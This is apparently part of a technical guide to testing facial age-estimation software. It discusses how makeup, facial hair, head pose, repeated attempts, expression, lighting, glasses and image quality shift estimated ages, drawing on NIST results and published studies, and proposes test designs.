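A tester can draw a change of appearance onto a photograph with a fixed program, have a generative model edit the photograph, or apply the change to a volunteer's face. The choice of method affects both the result and how it should be interpreted.

Sarridis and colleagues mainly used digital overlays. Their program locates landmarks on the face and uses them to position stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick. The original and altered versions come from one photograph, so they differ only in the overlay. Anyone with the program and the photographs can reproduce the images exactly. A useful extra control is to place a mark of similar size and darkness where it does not resemble facial hair, which shows whether the estimator reacts to stubble or to any unfamiliar mark.

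The weakness of overlays is that they look drawn on and don't reflect light as hair or powder would. To see how much this mattered, Sarridis and colleagues repeated the changes with Stable Diffusion 2, a generative model that redraws part of a picture. The table gives average flip rates across seven models and three photo collections.

| Change | Digital overlay | Generative edit |
|---|---|---|
| Beard | 20.8% | 36.3% |
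| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% |

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the larger effects to greater realism. They may be right, but a generative model can also alter skin texture or jaw outline, and they report no edit that left the face unchanged. Loss of detail alone could also change the estimate. At the March workshop, Christopher Gaul of the supplier Cognitec said that poor images tend to pull estimates towards the average age, which would raise a child's. An edit that slightly blurs a child's skin might therefore raise the estimate even if it added no beard.

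The editor's instructions can introduce a further bias. Shen and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for makeup "that adds apparent age" and for wrinkles like those of someone aged 35 to 50. An editor that follows such a request may make the whole face look older, in which case the makeup alone does not explain a higher age estimate. An instruction that names only the cosmetic would make the test fairer.

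Generative edits are also hard to repeat because the same photograph and instruction produce a different picture each time. Shen and colleagues did not measure how much their results varied between runs. The editor also failed to produce a usable bearded version of 22 faces. Minors made up 86% of those faces, compared with 51% of the whole test set, so the failures mainly removed the people the test was about. Shen and colleagues think the true conversion rate could be higher as a result.

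Both digital methods bypass the camera, so they can't show how stubble drawn on a face looks under a bedroom lamp after the phone has sharpened and compressed the picture, or how a complete product with a liveness check would respond. Both papers therefore leave tests with physically altered faces to future work.

Physical application is the most realistic method and the hardest to standardise, because a pencilled moustache comes out differently each time. Good records help. *Facial cosmetics database and impact analysis on automatic face recognition* (Eckert, Kose and Dugelay, 2013) describes a collection with several pictures of each person, with and without makeup, and notes on how much makeup each picture shows and where. An age-estimation test could keep similar notes and have one trained person apply a measured amount from a template. It also needs the repeat photograph, because every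 physical comparison involves two separate pictures.

The main obstacle to a physical test is that the participants have to be children. Shen and colleagues chose simulation to avoid applying cosmetics to minors and photographing them. A physical test requires a parent's consent, the child's agreement, the right to stop at any time, and secure storage with an early deletion date for the pictures. It could also teach children which disguise works, so the tester should withhold individual results from them and use a copy of the software not connected to a live service.

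Peers can also influence whether a child takes part. Andrew Hammond of the testing firm KJR, who described Australia's 2025 age assurance trial at the workshop, said that some prospective participants in schools opted out, but many of them joined after watching classmates take part. Watching may have reassured them, or they may have felt left out. Asking each child in private would make refusal easier. Simulation doesn't remove every ethical problem, because the children in public photo collections may never have agreed to this use, and a commercial image editor receives pictures of their faces.

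Adult volunteers can replace children for part of the work. With a challenge age of 25, a tester can find out whether stubble raises 19-year-olds' estimated ages above that threshold. But Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, stressed at the workshop that the people tested must match the intended use, and a 19-year-old's face may be a poor guide to a 13-year-old's.

A reasonable compromise is to screen many changes with digital overlays, then physically apply the few with the largest effects to a smaller group of consenting volunteers. If the overlays are added to each volunteer's own bare photograph, the digital and physical shifts in estimated age can be compared directly. If the two shifts agree closely, the larger digital test becomes more credible, at least for that change and that product. Otherwise, the physical result should take precedence.

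## Testing head pose and repeated attempts

A tester can draw stubble onto a stored photograph, but a tilted head usually needs a new picture, because the tilt hides some parts of the face and reveals others. Tilted heads are also common in ordinary use, since a phone resting on a desk captures the face from below and one held high captures it from above. Nobody holds their head in exactly the same position twice, so each attempt at an age check gives the estimator a slightly different view of the face. A test of pose therefore has to cover repeated attempts too.

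### How a nod changes the proportions of a face

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* that roll greatly affected face recognition in uncontrolled photographs. Roll should matter least, because alignment can undo it, but they suspect that the alignment step failed on steeply tilted faces. They also suspect that earlier studies missed the problem because those studies may have used hand-aligned faces. Age estimation software usually relies on the same step, so a tester should give it the whole camera picture, not a face that is already cropped and upright.

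Alignment can't undo pitch, because a nod changes the distances between the features themselves. Measure each point on the face from the middle of the head at eye level, with height y upwards and depth z towards the camera. If the person nods down by an angle θ, the point appears in the picture at height

y′ = y cos θ − z sin θ

The first term shrinks all the heights by the same proportion. The second term lowers each point by an amount that grows with its depth, so the parts of the face that stick out move furthest. An upward tilt has a negative θ and raises those parts instead.

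The face in this example has invented measurements, roughly those of an adult. Its nose tip is 4 cm below the eyes and 11 cm in front of the middle of the head. After a nod of 20°, the nose tip appears at (−4 × 0.940) − (11 × 0.342) = −7.5 cm. The eyes, at height 0 and depth 8 cm, move to −2.7 cm, so the nose tip appears 4.8 cm below them in the picture instead of 4 cm. The table also includes a hairline 7 cm above the eyes at a depth of 6 cm, and a chin 11 cm below them at a depth of 8 cm.

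| Vertical distance in the picture | Facing the camera | Nodding 20° down | Tilting 20° up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline to eyes | 7.0 cm | 7.3 cm | 5.9 cm |
| Eyes to nose tip | 4.0 cm | 4.8 cm | 2.7 cm |
| Nose tip to chin | 7.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 7.6 cm |

The part below the nose makes up 64% of the distance from eyes to chin when the person faces the camera, 54% after the nod and 74% with the head tilted back.

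Proportions like these also differ between children and adults. The upper part of the skull approaches its adult size years before the jaw stops growing, so a child has a relatively large forehead and a short lower face. In the example, nodding down makes the proportions more like a child's, and tilting up makes them more like an adult's. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics said at the March 2026 workshop that estimators tend to assess skin texture, face shape and structural ratios, according to Biometric Update, so a change in the ratios could plausibly change the estimated age.

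The geometry explains why an error is possible, but not whether a given model will estimate too high or too low. A model that relies mainly on skin texture may be barely affected by the ratios, or may be affected by the shadows that a tilt casts under the brow and nose. If many of the teenagers in the training set photographed themselves from above, the model could also learn to associate that angle with youth, regardless of how it changes the appearance of the chin.

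Yaw narrows the face in the image but doesn't change its height. A 30° turn reduces the distance between the eyes by 13%. Software that scales every face so that the eyes are a fixed distance apart would make the turned face about 15% taller than the same face seen from the front. Part of the far cheek also disappears from view.

Both calculations ignore perspective, which has a noticeable effect at arm's length. With the camera 42 cm from the eyes, a nose tip 3 cm closer to the camera looks about 8% larger than it would at the depth of the eyes. A participant who leans in while tilting their head therefore changes the perspective distortion as well as the head's angle.

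An estimator can only learn to allow for these changes if its training photographs include them. In their survey *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship*, Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic (2018) point out that two widely used photo collections, FG-NET and MORPH, contain little variation in pose, which makes models less accurate in real use, particularly on extreme poses. Larger collections gathered from the web vary more, and commercial suppliers may train on their own pictures, so a buyer should ask which angles the training set covered.

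### What NIST's videos measure

NIST's border-crossing pictures contain many faces at an angle, with roll, pitch and yaw of up to 45°. In the August 2025 edition, 22 of the 33 algorithms had a larger mean absolute error on border pictures of 18- to 24-year-olds than on the posed office photographs. Nine had a smaller error and two had the same error. But the border pictures also have lower contrast and resolution, and Hanaoka and colleagues did not separate the effect of head orientation from the effects of these other differences.

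Two sets of videos, whose results NIST first announced in February 2025, come closer to isolating it. One shows 482 people looking straight at the camera for 30 seconds at 30 frames per second. They have no task to perform and are largely motionless, apart from an occasional blink, swallow or slight movement of the head. The algorithm estimates an age for each frame separately, and NIST averages the estimates for each clip. The noise statistic, written η, is the average distance of the single-frame estimates from the average for their own clip:

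η = (1/number of frames) × Σ |estimate for a frame − average estimate for that clip|

If four frames of one person give age estimates of 17, 18, 19 and 18, the clip's average is 18 and the noise is half a year. Hanaoka and colleagues call the noise statistic a mean, although their printed formula leaves out the division by the number of frames.

A low η does not mean the estimates are accurate, since software that estimated everyone's age as 30 would have an η of zero. NIST also leaves frames without an estimate out of each clip's average, so an algorithm that gives no estimate for difficult frames may look steadier than one that gives an estimate for every frame. All the frames come from the same half-minute, so the person's hair, clothes and room hardly change, and estimates from two visits to a website on different days could differ more than η suggests.

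The other set of videos tests yaw. It has 29 clips, one per person, again 30 seconds long at 30 frames per second. Each person looks at the camera, turns their head right, back to the front, left and back again, then faces forward for more than ten seconds. Each person's largest turn is between 30° and 60°. Separate software estimates the yaw in each frame.

For each clip, NIST averages the age estimates from the frontal frames and measures how far the estimate in every frame is from that average. It then fits a line to the distances:

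|estimate at yaw φ − average frontal estimate| = u × sin|φ| + remaining error

The report's formula selects frames with a yaw below 6° as frontal. Its text defines them as frames with a yaw above 6°, which is evidently a slip. The fit gives the yaw coefficient u, in years. An algorithm with a coefficient of 4 should differ from its own frontal estimate by 2.0 years at 30°, 2.8 years at 45° and 3.5 years at 60°.

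Because the sine of 90° is 1, u is the deviation the line predicts for a full profile view. Terekhin (2025), in *NIST's Latest Evaluation of Age Estimation Solutions*, a buyer's guide from the supplier Regula, describes the coefficient as the added error for a 90° turn and warns that the clips rarely go beyond 60°. The NIST report confirms both points. The value at 90° is thus an extrapolation, and a buyer should halve the coefficient to get the predicted deviation at 30°, an angle all the participants reached.

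The coefficient has other limits for age checks. Taking absolute values removes the direction of the change, so an estimator that adds three years to turned faces can score the same as one that subtracts three, although only added years would let more children through. Terekhin suggests a slightly higher threshold where side-on views are common, but u alone isn't enough to determine whether that would help or how much higher the threshold should be. A deviation also doesn't always mean a larger error. If the software estimates a 16-year-old's age as 19 from the front and 16 from the side, the side view raises the coefficient even though it gives the right age.

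Ordinary noise also raises the coefficient. The printed formula has no constant term, so any deviation in a turned frame counts as an effect of yaw. Suppose an estimator does not react to yaw at all, but its estimates vary by an average of one year from frame to frame. If all the turned frames were at 45°, its coefficient would still be about 1.4. It makes sense to look at η and u together and to be wary of small differences in u between products, since there were only 29 subjects, whose ages Hanaoka and colleagues do not give.

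NIST lists the values of η and u for each algorithm under the variability tab of its project page, not in the report. Readers can find the best and worst performers on each test there. The ranking may differ from the one for accuracy, because both statistics compare an algorithm with itself and don't use the person's true age.

No published study appears to have measured how pitch, meaning nodding or tilting the head back, changes an age estimate. The turning clips cover yaw, the border pictures mix pitch with other differences, and Sarridis and colleagues tested facial hair and cosmetics. Results for yaw are a poor substitute because nodding changes the vertical proportions of the face in the image, unlike turning sideways. A supplier that claims its product is insensitive to pose should therefore have its own measurements for pitch, showing whether any change in the estimate is up or down.

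### How repeated attempts exploit variation

The variation that NIST measures matters more when a service allows several attempts, because a child who gets a low estimate can try again and needs only one high estimate to pass. It would matter little if everyone had one attempt and the errors went equally in both directions.

Suppose a 16-year-old tries to enter a service with a threshold of 18. The estimates for this person follow a bell curve centred on 16, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The chance of an estimate of 18 or more on one attempt, p, is then about 9%. For n independent attempts,

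chance of passing at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. If the standard deviation is 2.5 years, p is 21% and the chance over five attempts is 70%.

| Number of attempts | Standard deviation 1.5 years | Standard deviation 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 91% |
| 20 | 85% | 99% |

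Noah Kalina's daily portraits provide a rough check on whether these standard deviations are realistic. Across the 33 algorithms, the average change in his estimated age from one photograph to the next ranges from 0.95 to 3.10 years, with a median of 1.60. Two independent values from the same bell curve differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations. The median algorithm therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years and the noisiest about 2.7, so the two columns roughly represent a typical algorithm and a very noisy one. But Kalina was an adult in all the photographs, and estimates for teenagers may vary less.

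The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. Five scans in the same bedroom within two minutes share the same lighting, phone and haircut, so their errors will be similar. If all five estimates were identical, the chance of passing would stay at 9%. For real attempts in quick succession, the chance is probably between 9% and 38%, and it should be closer to 38% for attempts on different days or in different rooms.

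A more common mistake would be to use the standard deviation from a published accuracy table, which combines two kinds of error. Some 16-year-olds look older than they are in every picture, and everyone's estimate varies from picture to picture. Only the variation between pictures of the same person gives a child a new chance with each attempt.

Suppose the estimates for a large group of 16-year-olds have a total standard deviation of 2.5 years. This could combine 2.0 years between people and 1.5 years between pictures of one person, since 2.0² + 1.5² = 2.5². On the first attempt, 21% of the group would pass, as in the table. After five attempts, about 45% would have passed at least once, well short of 70%, because children who look young for their age would gain little from trying again.

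The same distinction matters for a challenge age. If estimates for 16-year-olds centre on 16 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the chance of an estimate of 25 or older is about 1 in 6,000 per attempt. Even with five attempts, fewer than one child in a thousand would pass. Yet the middle algorithm in NIST's test put 4.7% of 16-year-olds at 25 or older, which is too many to come from ordinary variation around the correct age. Many of them are probably people whose age the software consistently overestimates, and they may pass on the first attempt.

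Users who change their pose between attempts can do better than the table suggests. If a certain tilt raised a 16-year-old's average estimate to 17 and left the standard deviation at 1.5 years, one attempt would pass 25% of the time and at least one of five would pass 77% of the time. A pose effect that averages only one year would double the chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The user would not have to know in advance which tilt works, because they could learn from each pass or refusal.

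A single scan can contain hidden extra attempts. If a product records a video and passes anyone whose estimate reaches the threshold in any one frame, each clip gives the user many chances to pass, whereas a product that averages its frames produces one result per clip. The tester needs to know which rule the product applies, and whether it also uses frames recorded while the user turns their head for a liveness check.

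A second attempt is worth allowing because it reduces wrong refusals of adults. A 20-year-old whose estimates are centred on 20, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 years, has a 9% chance of being wrongly refused at a threshold of 18. With two independent attempts, the chance of being refused both times is under 1%. Limiting retries therefore means that more adults are wrongly refused, and a test should measure how much adults and children each benefit from another try.

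### A test of pose and retries

A pose test can use the same participants to measure how each angle changes the estimate and how often a child gets through the complete product after several attempts. The tester needs the estimated age in single frames for the first measurement, but only the pass or refusal for the second.

| Part of the test | Positions | Scans per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal control | Facing the camera, at the start and end of each session | 2 clips in each of 3 sessions |
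| Yaw | 15°, 30° and 45° to each side | 1 clip per angle in each session |
| Pitch | 10°, 20° and 30° up and down | 1 clip per angle in each session |
| Roll | 15° and 30° towards each shoulder | 1 clip per angle in each session |
| Retries | Facing the camera as in normal use | 5 complete attempts in each session |

The widest angle, 45°, matches the limit in NIST's border pictures, and the smaller angles cover the head movements people make without thinking. Pitch needs at least as many steps as yaw because nobody has published results for it. Combinations, such as a turned and lowered head, can be tested after the separate effects are known. The angles should come in random order, and the frontal clip at the end shows whether anything other than pose has changed since the start.

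Participants are bad at judging a 20° nod, so the tester should measure the actual angle in each frame. NIST tests software that does this in a separate evaluation of image defects, where pitch, yaw and roll are among the measures that developers supply most often. This software also makes errors, so it is safer to report results for bands of a few degrees than for exact angles. Participants should keep their eyes on the camera, as they would when using a phone, and stay at the same distance from it.

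Light is hard to hold constant because when a person turns towards a window, the shadows on their face change along with the pose. Soft, even light from both sides reduces the problem. As a check, the tester can repeat a few angles by moving the camera around a participant who keeps still, which changes the view of the face but not the light falling on it. If the two methods give different shifts in estimated age, some of the apparent pose effect is due to lighting.

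One second of video at each angle, about 30 frames, is enough for most purposes. Suppose the difference between a participant's tilted and frontal estimates varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and each frame adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 year. With 30 frames from one session, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.5 years. Recording 300 frames in that session would hardly change it, but taking ten frames from each of three sessions, the same total of 30, would reduce it to about 0.9 years. It is therefore much better to record more sessions, preferably on different days, than longer clips.

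Participants should put the phone down and pick it up again between attempts, so that each attempt involves a new position. They should complete all five attempts even if an early one passes, because stopping at the first pass would hide how consistent the results are. The tester can then compare the measured share of children who pass at least once with the share that the formula predicts. If 9% of single attempts pass, the formula predicts that 38% of children will pass at least once in five attempts. A measured share of only 20% would show that the passes are concentrated among certain children or sessions.

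The report should give the average shift for each angle with its sign, keeping left, right, up and down separate so that opposite effects do not cancel. It should also give the flip rate for each angle, with the flip rate between the two frontal clips as the control. For the retries, it should give the share of children at each exact age who have passed after one, two, three and five attempts, and the number of attempts that the live service will allow.

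Many products reject a face at too steep an angle, and these refusals can make a flip rate look lower than it is. Suppose the software stops 100 children when they face the camera, and they all try again with their heads tilted by 30°. It refuses to process 40 of the new pictures, stops 48 of the children again and passes 12. The flip rate is 12% among all the children but 20% among the 60 who received an estimate. If the refused children keep trying at the same angle, with the same chances each time, the share who eventually pass also approaches 20%. The tester should therefore publish all three counts and say what the user sees after a refusal.

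An algorithm can also refuse some pictures and still estimate age poorly from the rest. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for 18- to 24-year-olds, Jumio's algorithm returned no estimate for 4.3% of the border pictures and 0.2% of the office photographs. Its mean absolute error on the border pictures it did process was still 5.6 years, compared with 3.4 years on the office photographs.

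## Testing expression, lighting, glasses and image quality

A child can change the picture without moving their head by smiling, turning off a lamp or putting on glasses, and a poor camera can change it too. These changes also happen when nobody is trying to fool the system. As with yaw, published results often omit whether they raise or lower the estimated age.

### Smiling and frowning

A smile folds the skin beside the eyes and from the nose to the corners of the mouth, and a frown creases the skin between the eyebrows. Adults develop permanent lines in the same places, so an estimator that treats such lines as a sign of age could overestimate a child's age. Anda, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation*, give this explanation for errors on expressive faces. But they also cite a 2012 psychology study by Voelkle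 and colleagues as finding that estimates for happy faces are mostly too low.

Both claims can be true, because "too low" compares the estimate with the person's true age, not with the estimate for their relaxed face. If a 40-year-old gets an estimate of 36 with a relaxed face and 38 with a smile, the smile has added two years but the estimate is still too low.

Other explanations are possible. Voelkle and colleagues studied how people perceive age, and people may associate happiness with youth. Software's estimates depend on its training photographs. If the teenagers in them are mostly smiling for friends and the adults are mostly posing for identity documents, a smile will tend to lower the estimate. The person's age may also matter. Lifting the cheeks hides some of the sagging in an older face, but a 14-year-old has no sagging to hide, so the folds created by a smile could have more influence.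 These are only hypotheses, but they are a good reason not to apply results for adults or human judges to software that checks teenagers.

Hanaoka and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-minute phone video of a colleague who talks, smiles and frowns, first in thick-rimmed glasses and then without them. The age estimates varied considerably even when he was almost motionless, and varied more when his expression changed. NIST reports that he was 58 and that the estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame. A video of one man can't show how smiling affects estimates on average, especially for teenagers, and the greater variation doesn't mean that his average estimate was higher.

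Anda and colleagues tested two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure Face API and Amazon's Rekognition, on a collection of over 21,800 underage subjects. The mean absolute error was 2.1 years for Azure and 4.1 years for Rekognition. The services also labelled each picture for expression, glasses and image defects. For each year of age, the researchers calculated the correlation between each label and the size of the error. They called a correlation of 0.3 to 0.49 mild and one of 0.5 or more strong.

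For Azure, the error correlated with anger at age four (0.55) and with contempt at age two (0.51). Fear, surprise, disgust and sadness had mild correlations, all at ages one or two. Smiling and happiness had no mild or strong correlations at any age, and no expression had any above age four. Amazon's service had no mild or strong correlations.

These results are weak evidence about age checks. The Azure correlations come only from pictures with errors of more than five years, so they show which labels go with the larger errors within that group. Across all the pictures, no label correlated strongly with error above the age of one. Anda and colleagues do not report whether the estimates were too high or too low. The study was useful in its day as a list of things to check, but it does not show how a grimace changes a 15-year-old's estimate.

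A paired test of expression could use one short clip per participant. The participant holds a relaxed face, a closed-mouth smile, an open-mouth smile, a frown and raised eyebrows for about a second each, in random order, relaxing in between. The relaxed moments serve as controls. People often lift or lower their chin when they smile, so the tester should measure the head angle and discard frames where it has changed. Children also differ in how hard they frown, so two raters who don't know the age estimates can score the strength of each expression from still pictures.

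### Dim, harsh and uneven light

The direction and brightness of light can both alter an age estimate. A ceiling lamp darkens the eye sockets and the folds beside the mouth, which can make them look deeper, while soft light from the front fills in the shadows. In a dim room, a phone amplifies the weak signal, which adds grainy noise, and then usually smooths the picture to hide it. The grain could resemble rough skin, but the smoothing could remove real lines. Too much light also washes out fine detail.

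The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. The 14-year-old who told Nansen and colleagues that darkness had helped him pass Snapchat's check may have been right, but nobody measured whether it did.

In the 2020 study, underexposure correlated with Azure's large errors at age one (0.81), and overexposure did at age six (0.36). No exposure label reached the mild level of correlation at any later age. The 0.81 is doubtful because medium noise and three kinds of facial hair that Azure wrongly detected on one-year-olds have exactly the same correlation, which suggests that one picture, or very few, produced all five figures.

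The study may also have missed an effect because it used Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For example, three pictures with low, medium and high brightness might have errors of 4, 2 and 4 years. Poor light doubles the error, but the correlation with brightness is zero because the error rises at both ends. Anda and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed such curved relationships. Amazon's service reports brightness as a number, so the lack of correlations for that service doesn't show that light has no effect on its estimates.

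A test should vary the amount and direction of light separately. The tester can first dim a single frontal lamp in steps, measuring the light at the participant's face with a meter. Levels of about 300 lux (typical of a well-lit office), 30 lux and 3 lux would cover most rooms where people use a phone. The tester can then move the lamp above the participant and then to one side, adjusting its brightness to keep the meter reading constant.

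The phone's screen also lights the face and may be the main light source in a dark room, so its brightness should stay fixed. The camera's automatic exposure should stay on because real users leave it on. It adjusts to the whole scene, so a bright wall behind someone can leave their face too dark, especially if they have dark skin. The background should therefore be the same for everyone, and the results should be broken down by measured skin tone.

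### Glasses

Glasses frames cover part of the skin around the eyes, where many early signs of ageing appear. Hiding wrinkles there would lower an adult's estimated age. Frames also cast shadows, and lenses reflect light and can make the eyes look larger or smaller. If older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, the estimator may also learn to associate glasses with age, which would raise the estimate for a wearer of any age.

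In the 2020 study, reading glasses correlated mildly (0.32 to 0.40) with Azure's large errors at ages 10, 11 and 17. No other condition covered here reached the mild level for anyone over 11. Swimming goggles had a correlation of 0.78 at age nine, but this result is less relevant to age checks.

Hanaoka and colleagues have better evidence because they compared the same people with and without glasses. Among the border webcam images, they found 9,181 travellers aged 14 to 36 with both kinds of picture, which gave 16,677 pairs. They used separate software to detect whether each picture showed glasses. They then compared the signed errors to show whether glasses raised or lowered each algorithm's age estimates.

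Glasses raised some algorithms' age estimates and lowered others'. Two algorithms overestimated ages more with glasses for both sexes, and an early version of a third did so only for women. A fourth overestimated more without glasses. Two others underestimated the ages of people wearing glasses by a large margin on average. The published charts show an average difference of roughly two years for the most affected algorithms. A buyer therefore can't correct for glasses in general by adding a year to the threshold, and even two versions from the same supplier may need separate tests.

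The pairs come from real journeys, so light, pose and expression also differ between the two pictures. Over thousands of pairs, most of these differences should cancel out unless they correlate with wearing glasses. For example, border staff might ask people to remove glasses only when the light causes reflections. The results also combine teenagers with adults up to 36. If the effect depends on hiding wrinkles, it could be quite different at 15.

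A child can benefit whether glasses raise or lower the estimated age, since a child who normally wears glasses can take them off. As with makeup, a test should also count the children who pass at least once, with or without glasses.

Participants who don't normally wear glasses can try one thin and one thick frame with plain lenses, the same two for everyone. Those who do should also be tested with their own pair, since strong lenses change the apparent size of the eyes. Participants should be scanned twice in each frame, once in soft light and once with visible reflections. A request to remove the glasses counts as a scan that produced no estimate.

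### Blur, noise and low resolution

Blur removes fine texture, and with it some of the evidence of age. An adult whose wrinkles disappear may look younger. A child has few wrinkles to lose, but the estimate can still rise, because a model trained to keep its average error low tends to fall back on typical ages when a picture contains little information. A simple formula shows how this pull towards the average, which Cognitec's speaker described, could work:

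estimate = w × age suggested by the face + (1 − w) × average age in the training set

The weight w is close to 1 for a clear picture and falls as detail disappears. Suppose the average age in the training set is 35. For a 16-year-old, a weight of 0.95 gives an estimate of 17.0 and a weight of 0.85 gives 18.9, so the loss of detail moves the estimate above a threshold of 18. For a 54-year-old, the same loss lowers the estimate from 53.1 to 51.2. These two shifts cancel out, so a test that averaged them would find no effect. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows why it is useful to report the effects of blur separately for each age.

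Anda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between heavy blur and Azure's large errors at age seven, and 0.31 at age six. They list resolution as a factor to study but report no result for it.

Hanaoka and colleagues compared pictures of the same people from two settings, the posed office photographs and the border webcam images. They used people aged 14 to 36 whose two pictures were at most two years apart. For each person, they calculated

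change in error = (webcam estimate − true age then) − (office estimate − true age then)

Suppose a girl was estimated to be 17 from an office photograph taken when she was 16, and 21 from a webcam picture taken when she was 17. The estimates were 1 year and 4 years too high, so the change is 4 − 1 = 3 years. A positive change means that the webcam picture made her look older, relative to her true age, than the office photograph did.

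In the report's worked example, the median change for East African women was 3.9 years with an algorithm from Dermalog. Only 24% of them had a lower error on the webcam. A shift of that size would use up more than half the seven-year margin between a legal limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25. Across all 33 algorithms and 12 groups defined by sex and region of birth, the median change ranges from −3.4 to +4.9 years.

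Hanaoka and colleagues describe a fall in the error as a better estimate, but their formula keeps the error's sign, so if the software already underestimates someone's age, a further fall makes the estimate worse. The figures are therefore more useful for finding the direction of the change than for judging accuracy.

The comparison between posed photographs and webcam images can't isolate the cause of the difference in accuracy, because light, resolution and head pose all differ between the two settings. Hanaoka and colleagues say they lacked the resources to study each quality factor thoroughly. The comparison suggests that accuracy figures for posed photographs may not apply to a cheap webcam, but a supplier can't use it to decide whether to ask users for more light or a better camera.

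A tester can separate the causes by making degraded copies of one good recording. One set of copies has 69, 38 and 20 pixels between the eyes. The first two values match NIST's visa and border pictures. Other sets add only blur, noise or compression. Pose, expression and light are identical in all the copies, so the difference in the estimates comes from the picture quality. An unaltered copy, saved again in the same format, serves as a control.

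Because digital copies bypass the camera, the tester should also mount two or three cameras side by side and record each participant on all of them at once.

### When a small rise in average error matters

*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) tested difficult images on a larger scale, to help police find children in large collections of pictures. The 20,560 difficult images had extreme poses or expressions, little sharpness or contrast, low brightness, or unusually weak or strong colours. The researchers compared the results with those for 38,924 more ordinary images.

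Their basic age estimator had a mean absolute error of 4.2 years on the ordinary images and 4.8 on the difficult ones, a rise of 15%. They had raised its threshold from 18 to 32 so that it would mistake 1.0% of under-18s in the ordinary images for adults. At the same threshold, it mistook 1.9% of under-18s in the difficult images for adults, nearly double the rate for the ordinary ones.

The test was not paired, and about 38% of the difficult images come from two photo collections that the ordinary set leaves out, so some of the increase may be due to different people or less reliable age labels. The overall figures also combine all the conditions, so they can't show which one reduced accuracy most. Still, given the shape of a bell curve, one would expect the false positive rate to rise faster than the average error.

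The next table shows why, using people aged exactly 17 and a challenge age of 25. In the first row, the estimates centre on 17 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Each other row shows one possible effect of a poor image.

| Effect on the estimates | Mean absolute error | Share estimated at 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 0.4% |
| Standard deviation rises to 3.5 years, same centre | 2.8 years | 1.1% |
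| All estimates rise by 2 years | 2.9 years | 2.3% |
| All estimates fall by 2 years | 2.9 years | 0.04% |

In the second row, the condition doesn't raise the average estimated age and adds only 0.4 years to the average error, yet almost three times as many 17-year-olds pass. Only those whose ages are greatly overestimated reach 25, and a slightly wider spread of estimates sharply increases their number. The last two rows have the same average error, but more than 50 times as many people pass under one condition as under the other. A supplier's statement that dim light "adds half a year of error" could therefore describe a product that passes fewer children in dim light or one that passes far more.

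### A small grid for combined conditions

Real users rarely have only one of these problems. A teenager may be wearing glasses in a dark bedroom and using a phone with a smudged lens. Many of Gaul and colleagues' images were low in contrast and also either blurred or dark. They selected images using eight rules, and because some images met more than one rule, the 26,409 selections included only 20,560 different images.

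Testing one change at a time can miss failures. Several small shifts, each harmless alone, can add up to a flip. Two conditions can also interact, so that their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate shifts. For example, glasses might make little difference in soft light but cast heavy shadows under a lamp.

A grid with two settings for each condition covers every combination. The example contains invented estimates for a 16-year-old at a threshold of 18.

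| Expression and glasses | Good light, sharp | Good light, blurred | Dim light, sharp | Dim light, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, no glasses | 16.2 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Relaxed, glasses | 16.8 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
| Smiling, no glasses | 15.9 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 17.1 |
| Smiling, glasses | 16.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 |

Starting from the relaxed face in good light, no single change takes the estimate to 18. Glasses raise it to 16.8, dim light to 16.9 and blur to 16.7, while a smile lowers it to 15.9. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the child can't pass. But four of the 16 combinations pass, and all four include glasses and dim light. The interaction between these two is

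interaction = both − glasses only − dim light only + neither = 18.3 − 16.8 − 16.9 + 16.2 = 0.8 years

Without it, the estimate with both changes would be 17.5 and the child would not pass.

The 16-cell grid needs only eight live scans from each participant, one for each combination of expression, glasses and light. The tester makes blurred copies of these scans afterwards to fill the other eight cells. At the end of the session, the participant repeats the relaxed face in good light as a control. The tester can also add one scan each for frowns, overhead light and the thicker frame, and any of these that causes a large shift can replace a condition with a smaller effect in the next grid.

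One child's grid is too noisy to interpret alone. An interaction calculated from four scans has twice the variance of a simple difference between two, so measuring it equally precisely takes about twice as many children. The tester should average each cell over all the children of the same age, and choose one or two interactions in advance as the main ones to test. With 16 cells, some combination will probably look alarming by chance. If an unplanned combination stands out, the tester should repeat the test on a new group of children before anyone reports it as a failure.

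The digital copies need their own check because a phone may already smooth the picture heavily in a dark room, in which case adding blur afterwards counts part of the same effect twice. The tester can measure sharpness in the original recordings and compare it with that of the blurred copies. Gaul and colleagues used a standard measure based on how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. If the dim recordings are already as soft as the blurred copies of well-lit ones, the last column describes pictures worse than the phone would normally produce, and the tester should state this in the report.

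## Testing cosmetics and facial hair

Glasses and dim light mostly change an estimate by hiding or distorting parts of the face, whereas stubble and makeup add features that an estimator may have learned to associate with adults. Two research groups tested this in 2026 by editing photographs. Their results are good evidence that some estimators can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often a real child with a makeup pencil would get past a live service.

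### Why a drawn beard can count as evidence

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training photographs but does not determine it. Sarridis and colleagues give the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. A model trained on them to classify gender uses hair colour as a shortcut and makes mistakes on blond men.

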